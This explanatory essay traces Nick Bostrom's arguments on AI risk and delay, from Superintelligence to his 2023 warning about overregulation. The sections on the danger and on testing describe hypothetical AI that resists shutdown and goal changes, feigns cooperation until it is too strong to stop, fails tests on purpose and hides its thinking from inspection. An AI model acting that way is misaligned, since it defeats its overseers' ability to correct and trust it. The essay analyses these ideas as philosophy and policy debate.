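# Nick Bostrom's warnings against overregulating AI or never building it

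## Who Nick Bostrom is and what Superintelligence argued

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who works on the long-term future of humanity and on what might cut it short. In *Superintelligence*, still the best-known book on the dangers of artificial intelligence, Bostrom (2014) argued that the first machine to become much cleverer than people could easily cause their extinction. In November 2023 he told Florence Read, who interviewed him for the online magazine UnHerd, that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence". The two views are compatible, but they favor different policies when governments decide how much to slow AI development. Bostrom's attention has shifted from the first to the second. He may have come to think the danger is smaller, or he may have kept his estimate of it and begun to give more weight to the harm delay would do. Telling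 which requires comparing his later views with what he believed in 2014.

### Career

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, Sweden. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile, describes him as a bored teenager who hated school until 1989, when he found an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy in a library, read it in a forest clearing and decided he had been wasting his life. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists studies in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and astrophysics and computational neuroscience at King's College London, as well as a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics.

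Bostrom came to the subject of superintelligence among people who wanted it built. In 1996 he found the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, who believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Khatchadourian notes that the Extropians saw superintelligence as a way to do this. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. When he began to write about catastrophic risks, around 2001, he presented machine intelligence as something that might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. Daniel Hill, a friend from his London years, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew naturally out of a wish to live forever.

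Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, says the money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million. A small part of that gift paid for a few researchers for three years, and at first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. In the early 2010s, as progress in machine learning sped up, Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general. Its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*.

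Oxford froze the institute's hiring in late 2020. Staff blamed the institute's troubles on the bureaucracy of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, and some also blamed Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young research scholars, resigned in 2021 with a letter in which he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to the Extropians in 1996, in which he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Some of the institute's staff disapproved of the apology. The university suspended and investigated him, and in August 2023 told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere. It closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the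 capacity to manage the institute, and that officials denied the email had played any part. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

Bostrom left academia and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he now works. His second book on advanced AI, *Deep Utopia*, came out three weeks before the closure. His press page, *Media resources and contact information*, lists another book in preparation, on an undisclosed subject.

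### Some terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. One such system could outdo leading mathematicians at proofs and leading diplomats at persuasion. In 2014 Bostrom also considered other routes to greater-than-human intellect, such as enhanced or digitally copied brains, but he judged AI the most likely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

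Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In one of Bostrom's examples of failure, an AI given the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins.

An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom explained to Read that the loss must be permanent, so a collapse of civilisation might not qualify if another civilisation rose centuries later. A global surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one.

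The last two terms concern whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter, so a disaster that struck after everyone now living had died would not matter. On an impersonal view, everyone who might come to exist matters too, and the same disaster could be the worst event in history because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed. A short section late in the 2014 book connects the person-affecting view with the case for developing superintelligence quickly. The book's argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on which view is right, since extinction in the near future is terrible on both.

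### The argument for danger

Bostrom set out the core of his case in a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The chapter draws on claims that earlier chapters defend separately, and those claims differ considerably in strength.

Bostrom begins with how fast an AI's intelligence could grow. In his model, the rate of growth equals the effort put into improving the system (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve further (recalcitrance). As long as human engineers supply the effort, growth is limited by what they can do. Past a certain point the system does most of the work itself, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty does not rise as quickly, growth keeps accelerating, which Bostrom calls an intelligence explosion. He did not rule out a slow version, but in a fast one the leading project could get so far ahead that no rival or government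 could stop its AI from pursuing whatever goals it had. He calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. The outcome would then depend on what those goals were.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he had already defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence need not bring good values. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. One objection is that there may be moral truths, and that any mind clever enough to grasp them might feel bound to act on them. Bostrom replies that the thesis would still hold, because a system could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully, and this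 would not make it less powerful.

The thesis is only about what is possible, which is weak grounds for alarm. Bostrom therefore adds that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is technically much easier to build into a machine than human welfare or moral goodness, so without a special effort the first superintelligence may well end up with a simple and alien goal. His case for alarm relies heavily on this engineering claim, which depends on how people actually build AI, and nobody knew that in 2014.

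The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals will usually help an agent, whatever its final goal. An agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. It also has a reason to resist having its goal rewritten, because the present goal would then probably go unmet. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources are useful for nearly any goal. None of this requires a survival instinct or any feeling. Bostrom's famous illustration is an AI that runs a factory with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of the universe into paperclips. Capping the number does not obviously help. An AI told to make exactly one million could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it would always have some use for more matter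 and energy to check the count.

Together, these claims imply that an AI could cause human extinction without malice. Humans might get in the system's way, their bodies contain usable atoms, and they depend on resources that it could use for other purposes. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". He qualifies the claim about resources, however. An AI that faces rivals of similar power, or that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, may have much less reason to expand. The dangerous form of instrumental convergence therefore applies to a system that has already far surpassed its rivals, so a reader who doubts the intelligence explosion also has grounds to doubt the later steps of the argument.

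### Why testing might not help

Bostrom argues that engineers could not show such a machine was safe by confining it and releasing it only if it proved cooperative, because good behaviour in confinement is useful to friendly and unfriendly systems alike. An unfriendly AI that understood its situation would cooperate until it was too strong for humans to stop, and only then act on its real goal. He calls this the treacherous turn. Such a system might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Engineers could secretly inspect its inner workings, but a clever enough AI might guess this and adjust its thinking accordingly.

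An AI could also turn dangerous without having been deceptive from the start. Suppose its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, it can best do this by working well and being pleasant. Later it becomes able to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal far more thoroughly. The goal was the same throughout, and the years of good conduct were not evidence that it was safe.

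Bostrom also imagines how this would look from outside. Driverless vehicles and military robots have accidents at first, but fewer as their software gets smarter. People conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. Those who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, whole industries depend on continuing, and the latest system has passed every test. In his story, greater intelligence makes weak systems safer but strong ones more dangerous, and people get no warning when this change happens.

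If a safe system and a dangerous one would behave identically in tests, then even a long record of good behaviour is no evidence that a system is safe. Taken without limit, the same reasoning would allow that a dangerous AI already exists and is hiding its nature. Bostrom accepts the first consequence for systems capable of strategic planning. He concludes that their makers must limit what the AI can do or shape what it wants, because watching it will not be enough. He does not say how far evidence from weaker systems should reassure us, so it is unclear what observation, short of success, would have led him to lower his estimate of the risk.

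The final step in Bostrom's argument is that people could not learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error, which makes the problem urgent. With most technologies, people try things on a small scale, see what breaks and stop if they must. But a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would prevent anyone from switching it off or correcting its goals. Bostrom observes that the number of failures of this kind is "either zero or one". The first system to reach that level would therefore need a working method of control already in place. Nine years later he told Read that people might need to get alignment right on the first try.

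### How sure he was, and what he wanted done

Bostrom hedged these claims heavily. He called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", admitted that his argument had loose ends, and warned in the preface that many of the book's points were probably wrong. He wrote that superintelligence seemed somewhat likely to arrive this century, but did not claim that a breakthrough was near. The chapter on doom gives no probability for it, so readers cannot use it to tell whether his estimate later fell. The closest thing to a figure from that time is in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview about the then-new book, in which the interviewer reports that Bostrom thought catastrophe the more likely outcome as things stood.

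In the same interview he said that a sane and globally organised humanity would postpone superintelligence until it had worked out how to build it safely. The book opens with a fable on the same theme, in which a flock of sparrows decides to find an owl chick that will grow up to help build nests and guard against the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The others tell him that finding an egg is hard enough and fly off to look for one. Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle, who objects to the order in which the flock does things. When the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced the book, it similarly described the aim as finding a way to survive an intelligence explosion by arranging the conditions beforehand.

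### Influence and early criticism

The book became a New York Times best-seller despite being a dense work of analytic philosophy. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, saying that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it. Ough adds that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject, and that Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures, Brundage (2015) reported that Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom. Brundage thought the book had refuted the idea that people could go on ignoring the risk, though he found it short of concrete proposals.

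Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another researcher compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. They were scornful partly because the machines of 2015 could do so little. Khatchadourian wrote that they could barely guide a robot to open a door. That reason no longer holds. The better objections were to the intelligence explosion, and Brundage collected several. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate skills, improved by many people in many places, so no single project could plausibly race ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, looked for evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds it up, as the model of effort divided by difficulty would suggest, and found surprisingly little.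 Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in machine learning, suggested that growing complexity might block further progress by both machines and humans.

If Hanson is right, no single system becomes all-powerful, and the version of the argument in which people get only one chance fails. An AI with bad goals would still be dangerous in a world of many competing systems, but people might have time to notice and respond. Bostrom's fear of a sudden takeover was therefore always more open to criticism than his claim that intelligent machines need not be kind.

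## What he wrote about delay and stagnation before 2023

From the early 2000s, Bostrom wrote about what humanity would lose by reaching advanced technology late or never, as well as about the danger of building superintelligence badly. These texts are the baseline for judging whether he later changed his mind, since a view he already held in 2003 is not evidence of a change twenty years later.

### Astronomical waste

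In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked how many possible lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so he based his answer on how many people an advanced civilisation could support with that energy. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and assumed it contained about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars.

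His main estimate assumes that future people could be minds running on computers. Machinery that engineers had already outlined could use one star's power to perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Ten trillion stars could run about 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans per star and still found that delay would lose more than ten trillion lives per second. The inputs are rough guesses, but he said that only the enormous size of the result mattered.

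Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the world as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though by these figures settling space one second sooner would do enormous good. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts for years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the available time, while an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

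Bostrom did not show his working, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the usable future lasts T years and humanity has a probability p of reaching it. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the value, so the expected loss is p × d/T. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 of the value. The two are equal when d = 0.01 × T/p. If T is a billion years and p is at most 1, then d is at least 10 million years. The number of lives per second cancels out, so the conclusion does not depend on Bostrom's computing estimates. It does depend on assuming that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that more good lives are better. Bostrom thought that many people who are not utilitarians hold views close enough to these for the argument to apply, including those who value noble character or meaningful relationships as well as happiness.

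If the delay never ends, d equals T in the same calculation, and the loss is as great as the loss from extinction. On the impersonal view, waiting fifty years for a safer superintelligence would lose almost none of the future's value, but a permanent ban could lose nearly all of it, unless humanity could settle space without superintelligence. A pause would be a mistake on this view only if it did almost nothing to reduce the danger or had a substantial chance of becoming permanent.

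Bostrom then asked what follows from a person-affecting view. His version of the view included people who will come to exist whatever we decide, but he explained in a footnote why they make little practical difference. Almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilise which eggs, so it changes which people will exist rather than making any particular future person better or worse off.

If none of the six billion people then alive would live to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of them. Bostrom considered that a very large disaster, but comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought that putting the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in their lifetimes below 1% would be overconfident, given the poor record of technological forecasting. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years could outweigh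 everything else in a person's prospects. This assumes that extra years and greater mental powers keep adding to wellbeing in a way that extra money does not, and Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than people of far more modest means.

On those assumptions, existing people benefit only if civilisation survives and they live until the technology arrives. Anyone who counts only the interests of existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom wrote that this should lead to an emphasis on speed. He had published the core of the person-affecting case for haste by 2003, though he presented it as the consequence of one moral view and did not say that the view was correct.

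### The dragon

Bostrom first wrote a story about deaths from old age in 2001. In the version he published in a medical ethics journal, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), a dragon has for centuries eaten thousands of old people a day. The king builds a railway to deliver them efficiently, and learned men explain that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. Then scientists discover a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and they petition the king, who is busy hunting tigers. Public pressure finally makes him pay for a missile, which takes twelve years to build. It kills the dragon, and the king asks in a broken voice why they started so late.

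The dragon stands for ageing. By the end it eats 100,000 people a day, which matches the roughly 70 deaths a minute Bostrom gives in his commentary. He calculated that if a cure arrived in 25 years rather than 24, more people than the population of Canada would die as a result, and he called the search for one "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". He argued against the belief that people should accept ageing gracefully. He thought this belief had been sensible while nobody could do anything about ageing, but had become a fatal obstacle now that research might succeed.

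At one point in the story, the king chooses to wait. A week before the planned launch, his chief scientist tells him that the missile is ready and triple-checked. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by some four years. The king thinks for almost an hour and orders her to check everything again. Bostrom gives no odds, but at 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year setback would mean about 146 million deaths. The extra week would therefore save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point. Afterwards, the king regrets the years of neglect before the project began.

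The fable doesn't mention AI, and it would be a poor guide to superintelligence without further premises. If the missile misses, people can build another in four years, whereas *Superintelligence* is about a problem that people may have only one chance to solve. Deaths from ageing are also a reason not to delay AI only if AI would bring a cure much sooner than ordinary medicine would.

### Permanent stagnation

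In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
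- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

A misaligned superintelligence would most obviously cause extinction, while a lasting ban on superintelligence would count as permanent stagnation if it kept humanity from technological maturity. Bostrom described three forms of permanent stagnation. Civilisation might collapse and never recover its present abilities, it might collapse and recover in an endless cycle, or its progress might level off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.

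A ban would produce the plateau, which need not be unpleasant. Humanity might last a million years in this state, with good medicine and decent government. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe because people would never gain such things as vastly longer lives, greater minds and the resources of other stars. This value judgement owes a good deal to the transhumanism of his youth. Someone who thinks it is no loss if possible people are never born, and that people need not become more than they are, could reasonably call the same world a success.

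A plateau is permanent only if something stops every later generation from changing course, so a moratorium of two hundred years would not qualify, however much it harmed the people living through it. Bostrom suggested how a permanent plateau might happen in 2002, when he listed a misguided world government among the existential risks. He wrote that a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to secure its rule against revolt. It could then hold back technology permanently. Two decades later, he raised the same possibility about AI, that people might deliberately stop progress and be unable to restart it.

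### Chapter 14 of Superintelligence

Bostrom applied these ideas to AI in a late chapter of *Superintelligence* called "The strategic picture". The chapter mostly takes the impersonal view and mostly recommends patience. He separated state risks, which build up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. Asteroid strikes and nuclear war are state risks. Creating superintelligence may be a step risk, and hurrying does little to reduce those, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

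He judged that the state risks were low, so a decade's delay at the current stage would add very little risk, while a decade of preparation could make the step to superintelligence considerably safer. Researchers would have more time to work out how to control a superintelligence, and humanity might become more cooperative and better at reasoning in the meantime. He therefore thought it could be preferable to slow the development of superintelligence, and that faster progress in computer hardware was on balance undesirable. He acknowledged that superintelligence might protect people from other dangerous technologies if it arrived first, an argument against delay that he returned to in 2023.

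The case for patience depends heavily on the state risks being low. Kenzi Amodei questioned this in comments in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of any other civilisation, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. Nobody knows whether that step is ahead of us or behind us. If it is ahead, something usually stops civilisations at around our stage. It is probably not AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised the galaxy would be as visible as they would have been. Other dangers may then be greater than Bostrom assumed, which would make waiting riskier. If the step is behind us, for instance because life hardly ever gets started, the argument gives no reason to hurry.

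A section of about a page near the middle of the chapter is headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed". Bostrom wrote there that on this view "we have greater reason to rush forward" with technologies that could pose existential risks. His reason was that almost everyone now alive will otherwise be dead within a century, and a superintelligence that turned out well could almost certainly find ways to keep them alive and healthy indefinitely. He thought the personal benefit of faster hardware, for example, would probably outweigh any harm it did by raising existential risk.

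In an endnote, Bostrom supposed that 1% of people die each year and that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, a number he picked purely for illustration. He suggested that getting superintelligence a year earlier might then be worth raising that risk to 21%. The two options give a person nearly the same chance of survival. Someone who waits the year has on average a 99% chance of living until the launch and an 80% chance of surviving it, or 79.2% overall, compared with 79% for launching now.

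The rest of the endnote matters more for his later views. Deaths fall mostly on the old and the frail, so most people have much less than a 1% chance of dying in the next twelve months. If superintelligence were a year away and one more year of waiting would cut the risk by a percentage point, most people would gain by waiting, and the same would be true the following year. Bostrom imagined a population that votes each year on whether to postpone and always votes yes, so that superintelligence never arrives, although everyone who ever lives agrees that it should arrive at some point. He expected poor coordination, limited foresight and people's other wishes to prevent this in practice. Still, by 2014 he had described how individually reasonable delays could add up to a permanent one without anyone having an exaggerated fear of AI.

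He also gave a rule for when people who value later benefits less than sooner ones should stop waiting. If they discount the future by x% a year, and other dangers carry an existential risk of y% a year, they should launch once another year of delay would reduce the risk from AI by less than x + y percentage points. With a discount rate of 3% and a background risk of 0.1%, they would wait as long as safety work reduced the risk from AI by at least 3.1 percentage points a year.

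The person-affecting view does not always favor haste. Bostrom noted that existing people would do better to postpone the risk if it were large and close enough. *Superintelligence 27* adds that anyone who holds this view should be scared of existential risk again once medicine offers even a modest chance of greatly extending life. On the endnote's figures, a year's delay is worthwhile at a death rate of 1% a year if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, while at a death rate of 0.1% it needs to cut the risk by only 0.08 points. The argument for hurrying is therefore strong only while people keep dying at roughly the present rate.

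### The bomb and the urn

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb and wrote that people would not be ready for superintelligence "for a long time". He likewise said in an interview about the book that a sane and globally organised humanity would postpone it. In the book's final sentence, he called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". That qualification fits an earlier chapter, where he explained that someone who cares only about existing people might choose differently.

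The bomb comparison may also explain why Bostrom said so little about a permanent ban on AI. A sensible child would put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he thought the chances that all of them would put it down were "almost negligible". Since he didn't expect everyone to stop at all, he had little reason to worry that they would stop for ever.

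*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the hardest of Bostrom's texts to reconcile with a fear of overregulation. In it, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, as nuclear weapons might have done if anyone could have made them at home. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. At present, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate on the gravest problems. Bostrom argued that general protection would require closing both gaps. He took this as a reason to support stronger surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it.

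Critics have sometimes read him as simply calling for a surveillance state. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objected that he considers mass surveillance necessary only for a particular kind of black ball, such as a biological technology that would let one malicious person kill billions. Bostrom made the strength of his reason for surveillance roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he also discussed the dangers of surveillance and global governance.

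Those dangers include the kind of stagnation he had described in 2002. A system able to catch every would-be bioterrorist could also catch every would-be AI developer, for as long as the system lasted. Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that better surveillance might reduce some existential risks but also make permanently stable totalitarian regimes possible. In 2019 he considered a general halt to technology and dismissed it as unrealistic, adding that if people could bring one about, the losses would be so great that the halt would itself be an existential catastrophe. He was more open to restrictions on particular dangerous technologies.

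### What was on record by 2022

In 2026, Bostrom published a model of how long to wait before building superintelligence, and its focus on people alive today surprised some readers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls that focus "very uncharacteristic of him", given how much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the vast numbers of people who might live in the far future. This is a fair description of his emphasis, since the person-affecting view takes up only the last section of the 2003 paper and a small part of one chapter in 2014. But both times he had already concluded that the view gives existing people a reason to want advanced technology soon.

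Bostrom did not warn in any of these texts that fear of AI might itself lead to permanent stagnation. He had identified permanent stagnation as a category, described a way in which stagnation could become irreversible, and modeled endless postponement, but he attached no probability to any of them and advised nobody to worry less about AI. In 2014 he recommended more research on controlling it, and he wanted developers to promise greater precautions as superintelligence came closer. He also had not said how much weight policymakers should give to each moral view. A reader in 2022 could not have worked out from these writings how much extra extinction risk he would accept for the sake of people already alive.

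## 2023: the warning that concern about AI could go too far

In 2023, governments began to take up the danger Bostrom had written about. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter, dated 22 March, in which Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and many others asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter cites *Superintelligence* among its sources, and 31,810 people have signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of its signatories had not signed the March letter, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has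 signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Altman had complained that the March letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. By early November, Britain had hosted a global summit on AI and the White House had issued an executive order.

Bostrom does not seem to have been a prominent signatory of either text. His name is missing from the first 500 or so entries in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy that a blogger posted in March, and from the roughly 190 names that the Center for AI Safety displayed under its statement in 2024. Both lists are partial, so he may still have signed. A signature would have told us little about his view of a ban, however. Anyone could sign the May statement without wanting a pause, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the March letter did not call for pausing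 or banning all AI research.

### The interview

UnHerd (2023) published Florence Read's interview with Bostrom on 10 November, on video and as an edited article. He spent most of it on dangers. He told Read that he saw no clear barrier that would stop the systems of the next year or two from escaping human control, although he did not think this the most likely outcome, because nobody knew what larger models would be able to do. GPT-4 had abilities that GPT-3 lacked, and a model can improve slowly at a task by memorising examples, then suddenly once it grasps the underlying principle. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, listened to the whole recording and noted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that Bostrom still expected a faster takeoff than most people did. So in late 2023 Bostrom still held the premise behind the most alarming part of his 2014 argument.

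Read then asked about the best case. Bostrom replied that all the paths to really great futures lead through superintelligence, but that the transition would carry major risks and people needed to be "super-careful to get that right". He said that over the past year or so he had begun "slightly worrying" about overshoot, his word for concern about AI rising past its best level. At the extreme, humanity would end up in what he called a permafrost and never develop advanced AI. He said this still seemed unlikely, "but less unlikely than it did a year ago". He gave no probability for it or for catastrophe from AI.

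He also said more than once that people were not yet worried enough. He thought the best level of concern was slightly higher than the actual one, and that AI was more dangerous than most people had realised. These views are compatible with fearing too much concern if worry about AI was going to keep growing by itself. In that case, people who had spent years encouraging it could reasonably ease off while it was still a little too low.

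### How concern could become a ban

Bostrom feared that AI would become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it. He expected herd behaviour to drive this, with people picking up the idea from one another until there was "a big stampede to say negative things about AI". The orthodoxy that prevailed five or ten years later might then become locked in, because governments would have AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship. Nobody would be able to argue for developing AI further, and a ban would become permanent.

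The argument depends on the lock-in, because a ban that rested on stigma alone would end when public opinion changed. Earlier in the interview, Bostrom had explained what might keep a ban in place. Governments can already collect phone calls and social-media posts, he told UnHerd, but they lack the analysts to make much use of them. AI could read everything, estimate what each citizen thinks of the leader and write each one a persuasive message. A regime with these tools might become impossible to overthrow. In such a world, fairly weak AI would help prevent anyone from building strong AI. Bostrom's 2002 scenario of a misguided world government that permanently holds back technology had relied on much the same means, but by 2023 some of them existed.

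Bostrom didn't explain how the same orthodoxy would take hold in rival countries. If a ban covered the United States and Europe but not China, or the reverse, someone could still build superintelligence. In 2014 he had thought there was almost no chance that everyone would refrain from building it. For his new worry to be serious, he must have come to think general agreement at least somewhat more likely, but he gave no argument for that in the interview.

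Bostrom supported this warning with a trend. He said that if the attitudes of the public and policymakers changed as much in each of the next two years as they had in the past year, "we'll pretty much be there as a kind of permanent ban". This is thin evidence. It covers only one year, in which concern rose from a very low level, and Bostrom himself attributed the rise mainly to people seeing for themselves how quickly the GPT models had improved. Opinion and behaviour were also moving in different directions. Six months after the pause letter, Albergotti (2023) wrote in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI.

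The demands did grow stronger. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its more than 134,000 signatories want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it.

A condition of this kind could also lead to a permanent ban without a stampede. The signatories of the 2023 letter had already said they wanted safety rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that no record of good behaviour in tests can show that a strategically capable AI is safe. If he was right and governments adopted the letter's standard, a pause that everyone meant to be temporary might never end. Bostrom did not make this point to Read, but it is close to his 2014 endnote about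 a population that votes every year to wait one more year. A ban of this kind seems at least as plausible as one caused by stigma, because it requires only that people keep applying a rule that sounds reasonable.

### What UnHerd's editors left out

Jordan Chase-Young, who welcomed the interview as a change of heart, transcribed about the last fifth of it and posted the transcript on Twitter. Mowshowitz reproduced it. The transcript differs from the article in several places, and some of the differences affect how Bostrom's remarks can be interpreted.

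The remark about surveillance, propaganda and censorship fixing an orthodoxy in place appears only in the transcript. The article includes the warning that a stampede might lead to a ban, but no reason to think the ban would last. The editors also made Bostrom's forecast sound more confident than it was. In the article he says that there "may pretty much be a permanent ban on AI", but on the recording he was describing what would follow if one year's change in attitudes repeated itself for several years. They also cut a passage in which he called the increased attention to risk "welcome", because people had neglected the subject for decades and would be in a much better position if they had used the time.

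Bostrom compared public concern to "a big wrecking ball that you can't really control in a fine-grained way", a remark that appears only in the transcript. The comparison helps explain why he was worried. If people could adjust their concern precisely, overshoot would hardly be a danger, since they could raise it to the right level and leave it there. Without that control, anyone who pushes for a little more concern may get a great deal more.

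The exchange that drew the most notice is also missing from the article. Read said that scholars of existential risk are always asked about terrifying futures, and asked Bostrom whether he regretted that focus. His answer began "Yeah, because I think, now". He said it should have been obvious for decades that AI would eventually succeed and that controlling it would be hard, but something like 10,000 people had been building AI and perhaps five had been thinking about how to control it. Now that others recognised the problem, he said, there was perhaps less need to add to "the sort of concern bucket".

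As a confession of regret this is very odd, since everything after the first word is a reason why he had been right to focus on risk. He may have regretted saying so little about the opposite error, or regretted that the work had been necessary. He may also not have been answering the question, since five of his replies in the transcribed part begin with "yeah". One of them is his reply to Read's next remark, that the doomerist work was done and he could go and do other things. There he immediately added that it was hard to say, because some people were still dismissing the risks. The rest of the answer best fits the reading that he thought more warnings had become less useful. That is a judgement about what to work on next, and it is compatible with any estimate of the danger.

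### No law that he called excessive

Bostrom warned about an overreaction but named no statute, agency or proposal that went too far. He mentioned the British summit and the White House order only to show how far the discussion had moved in six to twelve months, and he criticised neither. Neither published version contains an objection to the six-month pause. The delay he presented as absurd was a thousand years, and he thought civilisation would be unlikely to stay on track for that long.

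He wanted more of the one kind of precaution he discussed in any detail, which was testing before release. He hoped developers would check that each new generation of systems would not help people make biological weapons or commit cybercrime. He saw it as progress that companies had begun doing this voluntarily. His example was OpenAI, which had GPT-4 for about half a year before releasing it and used part of that time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He also wanted technical work on alignment to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and at least a general declaration that AI should benefit all sentient life. His warning in November 2023 was against a possible future prohibition, so it would be a mistake to quote him against the regulation that existed at the time.

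### Why he wanted AI before biotechnology and nanotechnology

Another reason Bostrom gave Read for not putting AI off indefinitely was that other inventions might kill everyone first. If radical synthetic biology comes first, it might cause human extinction. If people are lucky enough to survive it, they have to be lucky again with advanced molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, and then they still face the risk from superintelligence. If they build superintelligence first, they still face its risk, but if it goes well it can protect them from the other two, so the total risk is lower.

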